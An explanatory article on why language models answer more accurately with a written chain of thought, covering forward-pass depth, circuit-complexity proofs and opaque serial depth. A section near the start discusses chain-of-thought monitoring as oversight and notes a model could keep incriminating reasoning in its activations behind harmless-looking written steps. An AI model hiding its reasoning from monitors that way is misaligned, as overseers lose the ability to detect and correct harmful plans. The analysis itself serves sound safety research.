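# Reasoning gains and the limits of a single forward pass in language models

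## The accuracy gap and its competing explanations

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, and it can answer a question immediately or write out some working first. On many kinds of problem it is much more accurate when it writes first, and sometimes a model that often fails when answering immediately makes almost no mistakes with working. Jiang and Zhai (2026) measured one such case in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They described a line of between 4 and 1,024 people to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one neighbouring pair at a time in shuffled order, and asked whether one named person stood in front of another. The model answered correctly 77.1% of the time with reasoning switched off, 97.7% with reasoning at the low effort setting, and 99.9% at the high one.

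A *chain of thought* is the working a model writes between the question and its answer. At first, getting one took only a change to the wording of the prompt, with no retraining. In an example from the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), adding "Please explain the answer with the reasoning" to a sum about the price of apples leads the model to open with a remark about breaking the problem down. The steps then follow by the same next-word prediction that produces all its other text. Developers have since built reasoning models, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes as going through a round of training that rewards a correct final answer and lets the chain take whatever form helps to reach it. Many of these models have a switch or an effort setting for reasoning, which makes comparisons like Jiang and Zhai's possible.

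Such a gap may come from the model's design, its training, the problem, or the test. The cause matters because a better training method could fix a training failure next year, but a design limit would remain until the design changed.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Language models process text as *tokens*, short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word, a digit or a comma. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and all further computation works on these lists, which researchers call activations. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of *layers*, blocks of arithmetic that run in a fixed sequence.

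Each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It compares the list at the current position with the list at every earlier position, weights each earlier list by how well the two match, and takes a weighted average. The second part is a small network that transforms the list at each position separately. Its output is the input to the next layer.

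A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers. At the top, the list at the last position yields a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. To get another token, the program appends the first to the text and runs the layers again from the bottom. (In practice it stores its results for the earlier positions and computes only the new one, which saves time and changes nothing in the argument.)

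Within a pass, information can move up through the layers and forward from earlier positions to later ones, but it cannot move down. If a model computes something useful at layer 30, layer 31 can use it at the same position or later ones. Layer 5 cannot, because it has already run at this position, and at later positions it receives only what layer 4 produced. The result can reach layer 5 only by determining which token the model writes, since that token enters the bottom layer at the next pass. In Korbak and colleagues' diagram of the transformer, the chain of thought is the only path from later layers back to earlier ones. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, but there is no fixed limit on how often the model can use this path. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper,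 while writing T tokens sends the information through T passes in sequence.

The number of layers is a crude measure of how deep a single forward pass is, because a layer can contain more or less computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks the whole network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and counts the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n steps rather than n, because one can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log₂ T steps for an input of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the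 input raises the bound by only 20 steps. These figures are limits on what the architecture allows, and a single useful act, such as finding a name in the text, takes many elementary operations, so they do not amount to eleven thousand steps of thought.

This bottleneck is the main reason AI safety researchers are interested in the gap. One proposal for overseeing a capable model is to read its chain of thought for signs of harmful plans, but this is a dependable safeguard only if difficult planning has to pass through the chain. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why it might. On some tasks a model may *need* to write out its reasoning, and on others it may merely tend to. A tendency can disappear with the next change in training, and a gap that comes from a poor test or a training failure is much less reassuring than one that comes from the architecture. The *Issue Brief on Chain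 of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also regards this kind of monitoring as fragile. It is therefore worth measuring directly how much a model can do without the chain. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, estimates that GPT-5.5, with no chain of thought, succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019 (every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691). Even if a model does need to write out its reasoning, monitoring could still miss a harmful plan, since, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a chain can contain harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay in the activations.

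### Direct accuracy, reasoning accuracy and the gain

*Direct accuracy* is the share of items a model gets right when it must answer without writing intermediate steps. *Reasoning accuracy* is the share it gets right when it may write a chain of thought first. The *reasoning gain* is reasoning accuracy minus direct accuracy on the same items. In Jiang and Zhai's test, the gain for GPT-5.4 at high effort is 99.9 − 77.1 = 22.8 percentage points.

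That number looks smaller than it should because the question had only two possible answers, in equal proportion. Guessing would therefore score 50%, which is the task's *chance level*. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, correct for this with the formula (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the measured accuracy and b is the chance level. Guessing then scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. For GPT-5.4, the formula turns 77.1% into 54.2% and 99.9% into 99.8%, so the corrected gain is 45.6 points, twice the raw gain. Comparisons between tasks with different numbers of possible answers mean little without a correction like this.

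An accuracy of 99.9% with reasoning is near saturation, so the few remaining errors provide almost no information about ability, and the gain is nearly equal to the error rate of direct answers. The gain can also be negative. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on sorting astronomical alerts into five classes, found gains of 7 to 12 points for three large models, no clear difference for a medium-sized one and a marked loss for the smallest. Because the gain compares two ways of using a model, and either can go wrong independently, it does not measure how much computation a single pass lacks.

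### Four arrows among shuffled letters

A small puzzle makes the two ways concrete. Here are eight arrows in shuffled order:

D→B, H→A, R→K, B→M, A→R, M→T, K→D, T→H

The task is to start at R, follow four arrows and name the letter you reach. The path goes from R to K to D to B to M, so the answer is M. A blind guess among the letters is right one time in eight. Each arrow is one *hop*, and by this method the hops are *serial steps* because you can't look up the second arrow until you know that the first leads to K.

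If the model has to answer at once, a single pass must turn the whole prompt into the token M. An early layer could plausibly start by marking every letter on the right of an arrow with the letter on its left. A later layer could then find the letter that follows R, which is K. Three more layers, one after another, could go from K to D, from D to the next letter, and from that letter to M. Altabaa and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have found this kind of two-layer lookup, an *induction head*, in language models of many sizes. A single hop is therefore routine for a transformer. Four hops need four successive lookups, all between the layer where the model has processed the question and the layer where its answer is determined.

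When the model can write out each step, no pass has to follow more than one arrow. The first pass makes one lookup and writes K. The second starts again at the bottom layer with K in its input, makes one lookup and writes D. This continues until the model writes M. With forty arrows to follow, the model would write forty letters, but the work in each pass would stay the same.

Four hops could take fewer than four serial steps, though. If a model could process all the arrows at the same time, it could join each one to its successor, so that D→B and B→M become a double arrow D→M. Joining the double arrows would give quadruple ones. Sixteen hops would then take four rounds of joining and one lookup instead of sixteen lookups. A transformer that reads from left to right cannot quite do this on a list it sees once, because it processes each arrow without access to later ones, but it could if the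 prompt repeated the list several times. The number of hops in a puzzle is therefore only an upper estimate of the serial steps it requires.

### Limits of depth, communication and discovery

Suppose a model scores 40% on a large set of four-arrow puzzles when it answers at once and 99% when it writes the letters down. What could explain the 59-point gap?

One possible explanation, the *depth limit*, is that the puzzle needs more serial steps than the model can carry out in one pass through its layers. He and colleagues treat a pass as a constant-depth circuit and define the task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any such circuit of reasonable size can reach. If depth is the problem, accuracy should fall as the number of hops grows, and adding layers should let the model handle more hops before it fails. Extra arrows off the path should make little difference, and training should help only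 up to the limit. Running the model through its layers again without having it write anything should also restore its accuracy, because on this view the model needs extra steps but doesn't need to write them in English.

A different limit, the *communication limit*, applies to questions that need few serial steps but depend on much of the input, such as which letter occurs most often in a list of ten thousand. Attention gives each position a weighted average of fixed size, which can hold only a limited amount of information. A chain of thought would help here too, but in a different way, by letting the model go through the list piece by piece and write down running totals. If this limit is the cause, direct accuracy should fall as the input grows, even when the number of steps stays the same. Altabaa and colleagues saw roughly this when they tested five commercial or open models on whether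 a string holds more ones than zeros. With reasoning off, the models had some success on short strings and failed on longer ones. But small transformers that the same researchers trained from scratch on this task learned it at every length they tried, up to 256. Since a single pass can combine that much input, the failure of the much larger models needs another explanation, at least for this task.

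The third candidate is a *discovery limit*, meaning that the architecture could carry out the computation but training never finds it. There is good evidence that this happens. Altabaa and colleagues trained five four-layer transformers to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The strings were eight bits long, so only 256 were possible, and there were 65,536 training examples. The networks still got only 49.7% to 59.1% right on examples from their own training data. Transformers that solve this task can be constructed in theory, so Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to learning and optimisation. In another of their tasks, the network had to say whether a graph contains a certain connection. With the same architecture, it failed when it got feedback only on its final answer but learned the task when it got feedback on every connection. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis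 (2026) also distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it in *The Depth Ceiling*, after finding that models could carry out more hidden planning steps on a graph puzzle than direct training at that length had ever taught them.

Writing should help with discovery partly because it allows feedback on each step. A network trained only on answers gets no credit for learning three of the four hops, while one that learns from written chains gets feedback on each hop. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a more general reason. If each new token of a chain depends only on a short stretch of text before it, a model needs to learn only the possible transitions from one stretch to the next, and the paper proves that there are vanishingly few of these compared with the number of complete chains. For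 example, with ten possible states at each step, there are at most 100 transitions but a million different chains of six states. A model that has learned the 100 transitions can produce any of the million chains, including ones it never met in training.

This account of the reasoning gain does not rest on depth, so it would hold even for a network with more layers than it needs. Nadgir and colleagues also report that models trained on chains in which each token depends on a long stretch of preceding text do no better than models that do not reason. That result seems hard to reconcile with the idea that only the extra passes matter.

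### Two meanings of "intrinsic difficulty"

People often say that a model fails without its chain of thought because the problem is hard. This can mean two things, and one holds up much better than the other.

Low direct accuracy can mean that the problem is beyond the model, because the model does not understand it or lacks the knowledge or skill to solve it. Near-perfect accuracy with reasoning rules this out. GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 99.9% of Jiang and Zhai's questions correctly, so it understood the question and knew the rule. Xu and colleagues make the same argument from a control experiment, in which models that learned to write out their steps soon solved twenty-step versions of the puzzle. The argument holds only for the range of problems tested. In a separate block of questions about 2,048 people, which also differed in presentation, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% right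 in the original wording but only 65.0% after Jiang and Zhai reworded the sentences without changing their meaning. Altabaa and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of their tasks up to the longest input they tried, but not others, such as long binary addition. Where accuracy with reasoning is also low, low direct accuracy is not very surprising.

Intrinsic difficulty can also mean that the problem needs many serial steps. That may well be true, but it doesn't compete with the depth limit as an explanation, because a depth limit only matters when the task needs more serial steps than the model can perform in one pass. He and colleagues' definition of seriality reflects this dependence on both task and model. They treat seriality as a property of tasks, but define it by what a computation of fixed depth can achieve. So when an author rejects intrinsic difficulty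 because a model does well with written steps, that rules out the first meaning but not the second.

### Faults in the comparison

The remaining explanation is that the test itself produces some or all of the gap. Jiang and Zhai warn against treating their results as a textbook case of a model running out of steps, although they look like one. Their questions always concerned the two people at the ends of the line. Somebody who knows this can skip the chain of neighbours and find the one sentence that mentions Amy. If it puts Amy in front of Bob, she is at the front of the whole line. This takes a single lookup, even with 1,024 people. A shortage of room for serial steps therefore cannot fully explain GPT-5.4's 22.9% error rate, and Jiang and Zhai do not claim that their task isolates such a shortage.

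A model's answering habits can greatly reduce its accuracy. When the same researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in puzzles with the same underlying order, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions although "yes" was correct for only half. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models checked drafts that turned on words like "here" or "tomorrow", whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest effort setting. (Balanced accuracy averages over the kinds of item, so a model gains nothing by favouring one answer.) But without reasoning, GPT-5.2 recognised none of the correct drafts as correct, and it scored below the smaller GPT-5-mini's worst result at any setting,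 0.307. A fixed habit of finding fault would explain this at least as well as a shortage of computation, since the smaller model is unlikely to be capable of more computation in a single pass than the larger one.

Sometimes the two sides of the comparison are not the same model. *AstroAlertBench* left Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of its paired analysis for that reason. The choice of test items also matters. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), a study of models that answer in a single pass, used a reasoning model to select its items, so it treats that model's curve as an upper reference and not as a competitor. Ward and colleagues raise the possibility that their own measurements understate what a reasoning model can do in one pass, because the model is trained to write before it answers and a forced short answer may be unfamiliar to it.

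### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the expected effect on direct accuracy under each explanation when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest constant. "Hidden extra steps" means that the model runs through its layers again, or feeds internal states back into the first layer, without producing readable text.

| Explanation | More serial steps | More layers | Longer input, same steps | More or better training | Hidden extra steps |
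|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | Falls once the steps outrun the layers | Failure comes later | Little change | Helps up to the limit only | Rises, as with written steps |
| Communication limit | Little change, unless each step draws on more of the input | Some help, since each layer is another round of exchange | Falls | Little help past the limit | Rises if each step can gather more of the input |
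| Discovery limit | Falls at the first length for which training finds no method | Little change | Little change | Rises, above all with easier cases first or feedback on each step | Little change until training teaches the model to use them |
| Intrinsic difficulty: the model cannot solve the task | Low throughout, and so is reasoning accuracy | No particular pattern | No particular pattern | Rises if the model learns the missing skill, with or without a chain | Little change |
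| Intrinsic difficulty: the task needs many serial steps | As for the depth limit | As for the depth limit | As for the depth limit | As for the depth limit | As for the depth limit |
| Measurement fault | No steady relation | No steady relation | Depends on the flaw | Practice with the answer format may be enough | Little change |

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens put in place of a chain of thought. They give each layer more positions to work at, but their content does not depend on anything the model has computed, so they carry no result from the top layer back to the bottom and do not belong in the last column.

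The explanations are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A developer who builds a larger model usually adds layers, widens them and trains on more data at the same time, so a rise in direct accuracy from one generation to the next fits three of the explanations. Several can also be true together. A model might have room for six hops, have learned a method for only four, and lose a few more points because its training contained few one-word answers.

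### A gap without any hard limit

A large gap can appear even when the model is able to solve the problem in one pass. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and a model that works silently gets each step right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent and one wrong step spoils the answer, it gets 0.7³, or about 34%, of the problems right. If the same model writes out its steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it scores 0.99³, or about 97%. The silent model can do every step, and the 63-point gap comes only from its lower reliability. Such a difference in reliability is plausible because a written step gets a whole pass to itself, and the model can reread it later and perhaps correct it.

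Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, reaching 3% for the silent model and 90% for the other at ten steps. Guessing narrows the measured gap. If a model that goes wrong still hits the right answer with probability b, its accuracy over k steps with reliability p is pᵏ + (1 − pᵏ)·b. On a yes/no question, where b = 1/2, the silent model's 34% would appear as 67%.

Accumulating errors and a hard limit produce different accuracy curves as the number of steps grows. Accumulating errors lower accuracy by the same proportion with each added step. At 70% accuracy per step, the accuracies for one to five steps are 70, 49, 34, 24 and 17%. With a hard limit, accuracy stays close to perfect up to some number of steps and soon afterwards falls to chance level. Xu and colleagues found both patterns with the same puzzle. Accuracy collapsed to guessing when they trained models on ever longer versions,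 and declined gradually when they gave a trained model problems longer than those it had learned from. GPT-4.1's accuracy in Jiang and Zhai's test also declined gradually, from 98.3% with 4 people in the line to 73.1% with 1,024, but because of the shortcut, a longer line makes the text longer without necessarily adding steps.

Average accuracy can decline smoothly even when accuracy on every kind of problem collapses, if the test mixes problems that hit a hard limit at different lengths. A collapse, in turn, is as consistent with a discovery limit as with a depth limit. Changing the number of layers can help distinguish the two. When He and colleagues trained small transformers without a chain of thought, the length at which accuracy collapsed grew with the number of layers, as expected under a depth limit. In the small transformers of Xu and colleagues, however, extra layers did not overcome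 the failure. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model like GPT-5.4 because they cannot change its number of layers.

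## Proofs about computation of fixed depth

Some limits on what a model of fixed depth can compute follow from the transformer design alone, so they can be proved even for closed models, to which outsiders cannot add layers. The proofs come from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many simple operations a problem needs and how many of them must be done one after another.

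### Circuits, depth and three classes of problem

A *circuit* is a fixed network of gates that computes an answer from a string of bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. A circuit's *size* is the number of gates it has. Its *depth* is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through between input and output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when there is enough hardware.

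Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each number of input bits n. Theorists study how size and depth grow with n. They usually restrict the size to a polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. Without this restriction, depth would mean little, because a huge circuit could store the answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

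Three classes of problem matter here. The examples in the table come from He and colleagues, and the "word problem" in the last row is explained below.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of problems it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Counting, adding n numbers, multiplying, dividing, sorting, parity |
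| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Evaluating logical formulas, the word problem of every finite group |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which allows a shallow circuit to count. A circuit that can count the ones in a string can easily find the string's parity, which is whether that count is odd. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity. Roughly, this is because flipping any single bit changes the parity but usually doesn't change the output of a wide AND or OR gate.

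Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but nobody has proved it. Much of what follows depends on that conjecture.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

A transformer has the same number of layers however long the prompt is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) use this fact to prove that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the model stores each number in roughly log n bits for a prompt of n tokens, which is enough to record the position of any token or an average over all of them.

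In outline, the proof replaces each operation of the network with a small circuit. Comparing two positions takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications on short numbers. Attention also adds up contributions from as many as n positions, which majority gates can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

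The theorem covers *uniform* TC0, in which one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without that condition, TC0 includes some problems that no algorithm can solve, so comparing it with ordinary computer programs would make little sense.

Transformers are practical because hardware can process all the positions of a text in parallel, and the limit is closely related to this parallelism. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

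Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed a constant number of bits, with rounding after every operation. Such a model cannot keep an exact count over ever longer inputs, and they proved that a single pass then falls within the smaller class AC0. It isn't obvious which assumption better describes a real model. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, so the logarithmic assumption seems reasonable for prompts of a few thousand tokens, while the constant one is right for unlimited lengths.

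### The word problem of A5

The standard example of a problem beyond TC0 is about keeping track of rearrangements. Put five letters in a row, A B C D E. Let move p take the letter in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 back to place 1. Let move q do the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Then p, q, p has this effect:

A B C D E → C A B D E → C A E B D → E C A B D

The *product* of the three moves is the single rearrangement that turns the first row directly into the last. The product depends on the order of the moves. Doing p and then q gives C A E B D, but doing q and then p gives E A B C D.

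A5 is the group of the 60 rearrangements of five things that an even number of swaps can produce. It includes p and q, which each take two swaps. Its *word problem* is to find the product of a list of n of these rearrangements. With 60 possible answers, a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

Tracking a dial with 60 positions is much easier, although the problem looks similar. One can find the final position by adding up the turns in any order and taking the remainder after dividing by 60. TC0 circuits can do this because it is just counting, but no such total is enough to find the final result with A5.

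A theorem David Barrington published in 1989 shows that very shallow circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into a word problem of A5. If a fixed transformer could solve the A5 problem at every length in a single pass, then TC0 would contain all of NC1. So the claim that this problem is hard for a single pass is exactly as certain as the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. In the slightly stronger version that He and colleagues use, every family of TC0 circuits fails at all sufficiently large lengths, not just at infinitely many.

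That shows only that a shallow circuit gets *some* list wrong, so it could still be 99.9% accurate. To show that it gets nearly all lists wrong, He and colleagues build on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. Their method takes any list g₁, …, gₙ, picks random moves h₀, …, hₙ, and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ is the move that undoes h. In the product of the new list, each inner h cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁…gₙ)hₙ. The new list is completely random, but the original product can be recovered from its product. If a circuit were even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could scramble a difficult list many times in parallel, combine the answers by counting, and recover the right product every time. The conjecture rules that out, so on long random lists a shallow circuit's accuracy is at most 1/60 plus an amount that shrinks faster than any fixed power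 of 1/n.

At constant precision, the limits can be proved without a conjecture. A single pass is then in AC0, and on random strings of n bits no AC0 circuit can beat a coin toss at parity by more than an amount that shrinks almost exponentially with n. Composing rearrangements of five things is also provably outside AC0, as Li and colleagues note. In theory, then, parity is hopeless at constant precision but easy at logarithmic precision. Neither result explains why the four-layer networks of Altabaa and colleagues failed at parity on eight bits, because there are only 256 such strings and a small shallow circuit can list them all.

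### What a chain of thought adds

Each token the model writes gives it another pass, so the available depth grows with the length of the chain. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much expressive power this adds.

A very short chain of thought adds little. A model that may write only about log n tokens for a prompt of n tokens, or ten for a prompt of a thousand, can solve only problems that a program could solve with an equally small amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem on which such a short chain would help. Li and colleagues found that at constant precision, a model with such a chain still cannot solve problems outside AC0.

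With a chain of about n tokens, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can solve the A5 word problem because it only has to remember the running product, which has 60 possible values. The model writes the running product after each move, so no pass has to do more than one multiplication. With n² tokens, it can determine whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another. With a chain of polynomial length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

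The chain serves as memory in these proofs. Each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, and the next pass uses attention to look up what the machine last stored in the location it needs to read. Li and colleagues similarly proved that T written tokens are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can. One can picture each token as the output of one gate.

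The negative results are stronger than the positive ones because they hold for transformers generally, whatever their weights. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, often with idealised attention and small changes to the usual architecture, but training might never produce those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that running a chain of polynomial length with a large model may take far too much computation.

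### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues start from a transformer that somebody has already trained, by any method, and work out what it can still do without the content of its chain. For this they need to know how well shallow circuits can do on average. The *ceiling* of a task at input length n is

shallowₙ(d, s) = the highest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates,

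where x is a random input from the task, y(x) is its correct answer, and the circuit may use random bits. One has to fix d and s before letting n grow. Otherwise, at any particular n, a big enough circuit could store all the answers, and every ceiling would be 100%.

They distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is *inherently serial* if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. It is *average-case serial* if the ceiling on accuracy stays below 100% by some fixed margin for all large n, and *maximally serial* if that ceiling falls to the level of guessing. The examples below assume the conjecture about TC0 and NC1. S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five things.

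| Task, for long lists | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a 60-position dial | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A5, where almost every list has at most three moves that change anything | Varies | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| S5, random lists | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, random lists | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

In the second row, a shallow circuit can pick out the three moves that matter and multiply only those. It fails on the rare lists where more than three matter, so the task is inherently serial in the worst case, but a model could still get almost every list right in one pass. Worst-case proofs alone are therefore not enough to predict a reasoning gain.

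In S5, a partial shortcut raises the maximum accuracy a shallow circuit can reach. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and the product of a list is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. A shallow circuit can count these, which eliminates half of the 120 candidates and doubles the accuracy of a guess. A5 has no such shortcut, so He and colleagues use it as their main test case.

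### Necessity, Depth and Locality

All three of their theorems rely on the observation that running a constant number of passes in sequence still gives a shallow circuit. Each pass is a shallow circuit, and the depths of two, ten or a hundred passes add up to a total that doesn't grow with the input. Any such procedure is therefore subject to the same ceiling as a single pass.

The *Necessity* theorem applies when an experimenter replaces a model's written chain with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or the question again. The original chain no longer affects the answer, however many passes it took to write. The answer then depends only on a shallow procedure that produces the replacement and one pass that follows it, so the accuracy is at most the ceiling. A model that scored 95% on long random A5 lists would drop to about 1.7%, whatever its training.

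The *Depth* theorem covers a cleverer replacement, in which a shallow circuit reads the question and tries to write a chain like the model's own. Let η be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, where 0 means that they are identical and 1 that they never overlap. Replacing one with the other can change the accuracy by at most η. Since the imitation cannot beat the ceiling,

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η.

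For the model with 95% accuracy on A5, η must be at least 0.95 − 0.017, or about 0.93, so a shallow imitator would almost never produce chains with the right distribution. The tokens of a successful chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

*Locality* concerns the final step, where the model answers in one pass from the question and the finished chain. A shallow circuit given the same input could do at least as well, so any serial work that one pass can't do has to happen in the chain. In the A5 example, the last running product is the answer, so the final pass only has to copy it.

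These theorems hold equally if the model passes vectors of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, so they don't require the chain to be readable. For oversight, they show that on certain tasks work must go through the chain, but not that the chain will contain that work in plain English.

The proofs are also hard to apply outside mathematics, because for most tasks nobody knows the ceiling. He and colleagues acknowledge this for the school and competition mathematics problems in their experiments. If a model scores 20% after losing its chain of thought, the theorem implies that the ceiling is at least 20%, but it could be 100%, in which case the remaining 80% would be a discovery failure. In one of their own experiments, small transformers similarly reached only a quarter of full accuracy on a word problem with a ceiling of 100%.

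### Growing inputs and actual models

The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit. If a task is maximally serial, then for any fixed depth and size there is some input length beyond which a shallow circuit does no better than guessing. The proofs do not give that length, which may depend on the depth and size and could be twenty moves for one model and twenty million for another.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve one of these problems when n is small, and that their results do not rule this out. Any real model has a maximum prompt length, and no theorem of this kind can show that the model fails on prompts within that length, so He and colleagues had to run experiments to find the lengths at which small transformers failed at A5.

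So, given the conjecture, the theorems prove that some tasks have a depth limit in principle, but we cannot use them to determine whether that limit causes a particular gap. For many tasks, it is unclear whether the limit exists. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers how mastery propagates through a deep tree of prerequisite concepts. It is still unknown whether general TC0 circuits can carry out this process, even though it seems obviously serial.

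### Sixteen hops in four rounds

People often judge how serial a task is from how they would do it themselves, and this can be very misleading. The eight arrows from the earlier puzzle make a good example. *Pointer doubling*, the technique of joining each arrow to its successor, replaces every arrow at once with a longer one, by looking up where the arrow's target leads:

| Length of each arrow | R | K | D | B | M | T | H | A |
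|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop, as given | K | D | B | M | T | H | A | R |
| 2 hops, after round 1 | D | B | M | T | H | A | R | K |
| 4 hops, after round 2 | M | T | H | A | R | K | D | B |

After two rounds the entry under R is M, the same answer as before. A third round would produce arrows of eight hops, and a fourth would produce arrows of sixteen. In general, r rounds cover 2ʳ hops, so 1,024 hops need only ten rounds. Doubling takes more work, however. With a list of a thousand arrows, following sixteen hops one by one takes sixteen lookups, while doubling takes four thousand, nearly all of them for arrows that aren't needed. A transformer does a large amount of parallel work in every pass anyway, so doubling may suit it well.

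The A5 problem has a similar shortcut. The moves must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way, so one can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel. Sixteen moves become eight, then four, then two, then one. A list of a thousand moves takes only about ten rounds, even though this is the standard example of a serial task. Each multiplication involves two of the 60 moves and takes a small circuit of fixed size, so the total depth is proportional to log n. This is why NC1 contains the word problem of every finite group.

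A logarithm eventually exceeds any constant, so these shortcuts don't contradict the theorems, but they do change what one should expect of a deep model. Suppose each round of doubling took two layers, like the lookups in the earlier puzzle. The 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would allow 31 rounds, enough for about two billion hops, ignoring the complication that the model reads from left to right. No prompt contains that many arrows. If a model of this size fails at ten hops, a lack of layers can explain the failure only if the model follows the hops one at a time or uses many layers for each.

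### Opaque serial depth

Complexity classes ignore constants, so they don't distinguish a model with 20 layers from one with 200. To measure individual models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do between points that a human can interpret. For an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the relevant computation is one forward pass.

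Formally, the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but the depth of any polynomial-size circuit that computes the function is an upper bound. The simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four inputs by their weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and applies the function (1 step). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which takes 3 steps. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

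The figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B comes from the same kind of counting. Of its 62 layers, 52 attend only to a limited stretch of recent text and contribute 185 steps each. The other ten attend to the whole prompt and contribute 199 each at the maximum length. Reading in the token and scoring the possible next ones takes another 52 steps:

52 × 185 + 10 × 199 + 52 = 11,662

Much of this has little to do with reasoning in the ordinary sense. By the paper's formulas, 89 of the 185 steps in a typical layer are for normalisation, which rescales numbers to keep them in a convenient range. The bound cannot be converted into a number of hops or moves, because nobody knows how many elementary steps the model uses for each one.

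The number also depends on the counting method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, which works from a model's code and misses some simplifications, gives 14,856 for the same model. Such a bound guarantees that one pass cannot carry out a computation that needs more serial steps than the bound. It is useful for comparing designs, but it is far too loose to predict where a model will start to fail.

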